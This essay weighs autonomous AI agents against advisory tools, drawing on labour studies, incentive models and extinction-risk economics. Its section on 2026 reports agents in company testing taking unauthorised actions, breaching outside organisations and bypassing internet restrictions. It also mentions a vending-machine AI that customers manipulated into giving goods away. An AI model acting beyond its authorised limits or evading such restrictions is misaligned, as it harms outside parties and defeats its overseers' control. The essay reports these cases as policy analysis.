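Autonomous AI can make the least knowledgeable people worse off than they were without AI, but only if the AI is fairly weak. If it can solve only 42.5 percent of problems, autonomy reduces the least knowledgeable person's pay from 0.36 to 0.27, because the best human solvers switch to supervising AI workers and leave the human workers with less knowledgeable advisers. An advisory AI with the same knowledge would raise that person's pay to 0.425.

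### Studies of workers with AI assistants

Most studies of AI assistants have found, as the model predicts, that advice helps the least skilled workers most. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* describes a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which an assistant raised the productivity of novices and low-skilled workers by 34 percent but did very little for the most experienced. An experiment with management consultants found a similar pattern.

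In the model, this happens because an AI that solves 85 percent of problems is very useful to someone who can solve 30 percent and useless to someone who can solve 90 percent. But any theory in which AI passes on what good workers already know would predict the same result, so these studies don't test the rest of the model. They also measure performance, while the model's main predictions concern pay.

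Aleximas notes exceptions to the pattern in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of such studies. One exception comes from research on programming by Daniotti and colleagues, with data up to the end of 2024, described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Less experienced programmers used generative AI for 37 percent of their code and experienced ones for 27 percent, yet only the experienced programmers became more productive. Few programmers had autonomous agents then, so autonomy is unlikely to explain the difference. Beginners may have been less able to tell good code from bad. The model leaves out this problem because all advice in it is either right or visibly useless.

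Evidence on coding agents is closer to what the model predicts for autonomous AI. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor's coding software. Organisations merged 39 percent more code changes after Cursor's agent became the default. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6 percent more often. With older tools that only completed lines of code, less experienced developers accepted more.

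But how often developers accept code is a poor measure of how much they gain from it. An expert may accept more because she gives the agent clearer instructions, or because she can tell sooner that the code is sound. The developers were also supervising the agents, so the evidence is about partial autonomy.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

If firms already use AI in place of their least knowledgeable workers, the effects might appear first among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) look for these effects in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using American payroll records that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect, then compare how employment in them changed between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026.

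Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

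Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, which separate requests to do a whole task from requests for help with one. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand over whole tasks. A one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use is associated with a fall of about 10 percent in young people's employment. Use that complements people's work has no clear relationship with young people's employment and a small positive one with the employment of workers over 40.

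These results only partly fit the model. If age is a fair guide to knowledge, they match its prediction that autonomous AI, while still fairly weak, harms the least knowledgeable people. But the model also predicts that advisory AI helps the least knowledgeable most, and young workers show no such gain. It predicts changes in pay rather than employment, but the payroll data show little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, perhaps because firms find it easier to stop hiring than to cut wages.

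The results also don't show that AI has to be autonomous to harm young workers. When a senior lawyer asks a chatbot for a summary that a junior would once have written, the chatbot is a tool because the lawyer decides what to do with the summary, but it still competes with the junior. Ide and Talamàs's advisory AI never competes in this way because it can only help a worker who has already taken on the job.

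Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and three of their own checks suggest caution:

- Education: young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. The adjustment may remove the effect of some other shock to graduates, or part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at what formal education teaches.
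- Earlier trends: exposed occupations grew unusually fast during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT. They had returned to their earlier position by November 2022, though, and have since fallen far below it.
- Other data: from 2022 to 2024, a large national survey shows a gap of only 2 points between the most and least exposed fifths, compared with 13 points in the payroll records. The survey's margin of error includes zero.

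### Remote work as another explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that working from home may explain much of the fall in junior hiring. Juniors who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, which makes them less attractive to hire. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. The correlation between the two rankings of occupations is 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings are identical.

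Lambert and Schindler use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analyse exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each predicts about the same fall in the share of new hires who are junior. When they analyse the two together, the effect of remote work barely changes, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their results do not rule out large effects of AI on employment, because they cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

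The timing does not show which explanation is right. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler describe a sharp downward break in late 2022, which would fit either explanation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find much less support for the remote-work explanation in their own data. Adjusting for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduces the 18-point fall only to 15 points. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copy Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can, AI exposure still predicts a fall in the junior share of hiring. They suggest the results differ because Lambert and Schindler use online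 profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. The two studies also define junior workers differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the position.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart in Ide and Talamàs's model because both can reduce the least knowledgeable person's pay by the same amount. If remote work makes helping a colleague take longer, h rises. Raising h from 0.5 to 0.6 in an economy without AI reduces that person's pay from 0.36 to 0.27, as the weaker autonomous AI does. The higher h also reduces the most knowledgeable person's pay, from 1.58 to 1.48, whereas autonomous AI raises it to 2. The pay of leading experts might therefore help to distinguish the explanations, but the payroll records cover only base salaries, not the bonuses and shares that make up much of these experts' income.

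## The incentives to build agents and what works against them

The argument for needing agents ends with the claim that whoever wants explosive growth has reason to build them. But firms respond to profits and rivals, not to world growth. They might build agents even if people with tools could produce the same growth, or avoid them even if explosive growth were impossible without them. Their choice depends on how much they save by removing people, how much the AI's mistakes cost them, and how much they lose by holding back while others go ahead.

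### What a firm gains by removing people

Suppose an AI answers a firm's customers and an employee checks each answer before it goes out. The employee costs $60 an hour and takes ten minutes per answer, so checking a thousand answers costs $10,000. The AI makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of answers and the employee catches nine in ten of those, so the checks stop nine mistakes per thousand answers. Dropping the checks saves money if each of those mistakes would cost the firm less than about $1,100.

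A wrong invoice usually costs much less than that, but a wrong drug dose can cost far more. If the AI became ten times as reliable, the threshold would rise to about $11,000, and firms would have reason to drop the check in many more kinds of work.

Automation can save a firm wages without raising the economy's output. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson point out that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, for example because a very profitable product depends on what they know. Suppose such a worker earns $50 an hour but would produce only $30 an hour in another job, and a machine can do the same work for $40. Switching to the machine saves the firm $10 an hour but loses the economy $10 an hour, because $40 is spent to free an hour of work worth $30. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where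 workers earn such premiums. The American tax code adds to the incentive by taxing firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in algorithms.

Firms may therefore want to replace people even when doing so adds nothing to growth, but they do not always need agents to do it. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI that uses cameras and microphones on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through aircraft repairs. A person still carries out every step, but trained mechanics lose the premium for their expertise. The owners of compute have a stronger reason to prefer agents, because in Ide and Talamàs's model abundant AI that can only advise earns them no rent.

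### Where people slow the work down and where they improve it

People can slow down fast processes, and Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where players may consult a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among the program's suggestions. By Branwen's account, from about 2007 human errors, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. The human's job is now mostly to prepare the program's opening moves.

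He sees the same pressure in war. The US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that their approval was becoming a formality. American officials had insisted that a person would always make the decision, but by 2019, he writes, Pentagon documents had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would audit only afterwards.

AI can replace people unusually easily in chess because the rules never change, every game has a clear result and a lost game injures nobody. In most expert work, Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement. They argue that a system acting alone has to be nearly flawless, while a tool can be useful even if it is far from perfect, as a stethoscope is to a doctor. They give the example of an AI-powered vending machine that customers persuaded to give away PlayStations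 and stock live fish.

Acemoglu and colleagues overstate the contrast. A firm will accept a system with known faults if the faults cost less than the people who would correct them, as in the example of the ten-minute check. Adding a person doesn't always help, either. They themselves cite studies in which some combinations of people and AI did worse than people or AI alone.

In licensed professions, the law may require a person to do the work, whatever the cost. Aircraft mechanics in the United States, for example, must be federally certified or supervised by someone who is. Such rules protect licence holders by holding back both agents and tools that let less qualified people do more. With good AI advice, a nurse practitioner might take over more of a doctor's work, but the American Medical Association has resisted that kind of change for decades.

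High stakes do not protect human work indefinitely either. A driving mistake can kill, yet self-driving taxis are spreading through American cities. Regulators and insurers can compare their accident rate with that of human drivers because there are millions of similar trips to measure. An AI that decided whether hospitals should merge would be much harder to judge, because such decisions are few and their results take years to appear. Liability is likely to protect human work longest where mistakes are serious and the AI's record is hard to measure.

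Even there, the incentive to remove people would grow as other work was automated. In the earlier task example, an hour of human work became 20 times as valuable once machines could do 90 percent of tasks. At that wage, the ten-minute check would cost $200 and the threshold would rise to about $22,000. Firms would have the most reason to automate the tasks that were holding growth back. But richer societies also put a higher price on injury and death, so the cost of mistakes would rise too.

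### What developers are trying to build

OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might join the workforce that year, and Microsoft, Google and xAI promoted agents too, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*. Hadfield and Koh report that in January OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser as a person would, and in May it released Codex, which carries out multi-step programming tasks.

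Developers also want to automate their own research. If automation made one company's research 50 percent faster than a rival's, the company would be a year ahead after two years. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

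Anthropic published a different measure the same month, in a post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude led.

Both companies reported on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The companies compete for investors and staff, so they have a reason to present their progress as fast. Their statements are better evidence of what they want than of what they have achieved.

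They are also weak evidence that customers prefer agents. Acemoglu and colleagues think that developers pursue AGI partly out of ideology, because the field has always aimed to build machines that can outthink people. They add that the leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation, and that start-ups follow because they sell to the same corporate customers or build on the leading companies' systems. If so, developers might keep building agents for some time even where tools would be more profitable.

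### The case for steering AI towards tools

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that technologists, businesses and governments have too much incentive to automate. The title refers to a test proposed in 1950 by the mathematician Alan Turing, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson warns that workers lose bargaining power as machines get better at imitating them.

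He also claims that helping people do new things creates more value than automating what they already do. He imagines an inventor automating every job in ancient Greece. Nobody would have had to herd sheep or make pots, but people would still have had no antibiotics or aeroplanes. This is a good argument against judging AI by how well it copies today's jobs. It is much weaker against agents that could do research, since they might make such inventions themselves.

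Acemoglu and colleagues similarly favour technology that creates new kinds of skilled work. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. One of their examples of helpful AI is a Schneider Electric assistant that suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports for engineers to correct. It reportedly halved the time each report takes. They argue that the market supplies too little AI of this kind, though in the National Bureau of Economic Research version of their paper they claim only that it may.

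Neither argument implies that tools could match agents able to do all work. Acemoglu and colleagues think such agents are a long way off, so they compare tools with the imperfect automation that firms can buy now. Steering towards tools instead of that automation might raise both output and pay.

The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can tell which AI to favour. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he argues that expertise is valuable because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a skill also lowers its price. By that standard, he points out, teaching everyone to read would have been bad for the workers who already could. Acemoglu and colleagues lend his doubts some support. They guess that an assistant for cleaners and the app Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers use similar technology and differ mainly in what the employer intends.

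Gans would rather start the case for intervention from a specific harm that market prices don't reflect, as with pollution. One example is the risk that agents will harm people who never chose to use them. This risk is a clearer reason to intervene than the effect on the value of expertise, and it applies more to agents than to tools.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies, including equal taxes on labour and software, stronger competition law and public purchasing. Governments pay for 43 percent of American health care, so they can influence which AI hospitals buy, as they did with electronic records. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting these records, the share of hospitals using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent in less than a decade. Such policies would make tools more attractive but would not stop anyone from building agents.

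The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that humanity should not build AGI or superintelligence, at least for now. He would prohibit AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, but allow, under strict control, systems that combine two of these properties. His "Tool AI" is broader than tools in the sense used here, since it includes some systems that work alone. He expects Tool AI to displace a great deal of labour.

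In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre claims that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. He argues that narrow systems already exceed people at many scientific tasks and that millions of scientists could use them. He admits that curing diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but he thinks the delay is worth accepting because cures would be of little use if AI led to global conflict or the collapse of society. He gives no estimate of growth to support his claim that the loss may be small.

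Aguirre also describes work by Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and others on proving mathematically that an AI has some property, for example that a person can always shut it down. Programmers can already do this for short programs and simple properties. If they could do it for powerful AI, there would be much less reason to prefer tools, because such proofs could make agents safe.

### How much risk the growth is worth

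Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, weighs faster growth against the risk that AI will kill everyone. The figures here come from his 2023 working paper unless marked as new. In his simplest model, society should use the AI for another year if

δ × v ≤ g

In Jones's model, AI raises consumption each year but also brings a yearly chance of human extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times average yearly consumption of about $40,000. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction, the gain is 10 percent of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 6 percent, so society should go ahead. At a 2 percent risk, the expected loss would be 12 percent, and society should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

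Richer people have more to lose and less to gain, so v rises with consumption. With a 1 percent risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- If γ is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way.
- If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years. Consumption would be 57 percent higher, and the chance of extinction would be 4 percent.

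Explosive growth changes the second case surprisingly little. In a new calculation with 30 percent annual growth, society should still stop after about five years, by which point it would have accepted a 5 percent chance of extinction. Consumption would have more than quadrupled by then, and further gains would not justify more risk.

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole extinction risk once, when it adopts the AI, and consumption then grows faster forever. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and each person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. The 30 percent growth column is a new calculation from his formula.

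| γ | 10 percent growth | 30 percent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 63 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 6.3 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.3 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.5 percent |

When γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or more, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. Longer lives justify a far larger risk, because extinction and ordinary death both deprive people of years of life.

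Jones compares AI with no AI, but the choice between agents and tools depends only on what agents add beyond what tools can do. If γ is 2 and safe tools could bring 10 percent growth by themselves, the largest risk worth taking to reach 30 percent would fall from 6.3 to 1.5 percent. If agents also halved the death rate, they would justify a 30 percent risk, but only a 5.5 percent risk if tools could halve it too. The case for agents in this model therefore depends less on whether they make growth explosive than on whether they bring medical advances that tools cannot.

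The model can also be used to test Aguirre's argument that humanity can safely wait because it could still build AGI later and almost everyone would share the benefits. If γ is 2 and agents would bring 30 percent growth but no medical advances, waiting ten years would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk of extinction from 5 percent to below about 3.5 percent. If agents would also halve the death rate, even removing a 5 percent risk entirely would not justify the wait, because about a tenth of the people now alive would die in those ten years.

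These results probably make agents look too attractive. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, and he acknowledges that many would disagree. In his 2026 essay, Jones adds that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damage to a single essential system, such as finance, can cause a disaster. Society might then face much of the danger years before the growth. In a year when agents added only 1 percentage point to growth, that gain would justify a risk of less than 0.2 percent if v were 6.

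On this reasoning, wealthy developers should be the most cautious. If γ is 2, people who consume ten times the average should demand consumption growth of 69 percent a year before accepting a 1 percent risk. Developers who build agents anyway presumably think the risk is much smaller, or expect their rivals to create it even if they hold back.

### What held agents back in 2026

In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions that affected other organisations, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Both companies slowed some of their training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its *Path to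 Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September. In its announcement, quoted in the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company referred to work with "tool-use", where the AI operates other software, as agents do. OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to what testers authorised it to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

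Unreliable agents therefore harmed the companies that built them, and those companies changed what they did in response. But neither switched to building tools. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September, about two weeks after it announced the August pause.

Some company heads also called for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had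 delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). If the companies keep to the accord, agents may arrive later and be safer, but the accord doesn't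 favour tools over agents.

### Whether one firm or country can hold back

Two rival firms could both prefer a market without agents and still build them. The table uses invented numbers to show one firm's yearly profit in billions of dollars. A firm that sells agents takes customers from a rival that sells tools, but accidents caused by agents reduce the public's trust in both firms.

| | Rival sells tools | Rival sells agents |
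|---|---|---|
| **Firm sells tools** | 10 | 1 |
| **Firm sells agents** | 15 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more by selling agents. The rival reasons in the same way, so both sell agents and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 10 each by selling tools. Liability could change this. If courts made each seller of agents pay another 6 for the harm it caused, the second row would become 9 and −2, and the firm would earn more by selling tools whatever the rival did.

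Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026 in the direction we would expect from this example. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The pauses later that year are consistent with this, because a short pause sets a company back only slightly. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a company that stops for two weeks falls about 8 percent behind, while one that stops for a year falls behind by a factor of eight. A company that gave up agents permanently could survive by selling to hospitals, law firms and others that need a person to take responsibility, but it probably could not remain among the leading developers.

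Countries face a similar problem on a larger scale. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 6 percent, the first will be almost eight times as large as the second after ten years. The slower country would not become poorer, and it might gain a good deal from agents without building any, because it could use the faster country's inventions and buy its cheap goods. But it would find the military consequences of being so far behind much harder to accept.

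Aguirre replies that a race between the United States and China would only determine which loses control to superintelligence first. That gives both a reason to stop only if both governments believe the danger is real. On the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, he writes that limits would need international cooperation, "but less than one might think". According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. They are still far from limiting what either may build.

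A treaty that allowed powerful tools and banned only agents would be hard to enforce, since a short program can turn a good question-answering AI into an agent. Countries that kept to tools could switch to agents quickly if others cheated, which would make joining less risky but also give their rivals less reason to trust them. Aguirre proposes security mechanisms built into chips and limits on computing power, which inspectors could check more easily than how people use a program. Those limits would also restrict the most powerful tools, so a treaty that reliably prevented agents would probably give up some of the growth that tools could bring.
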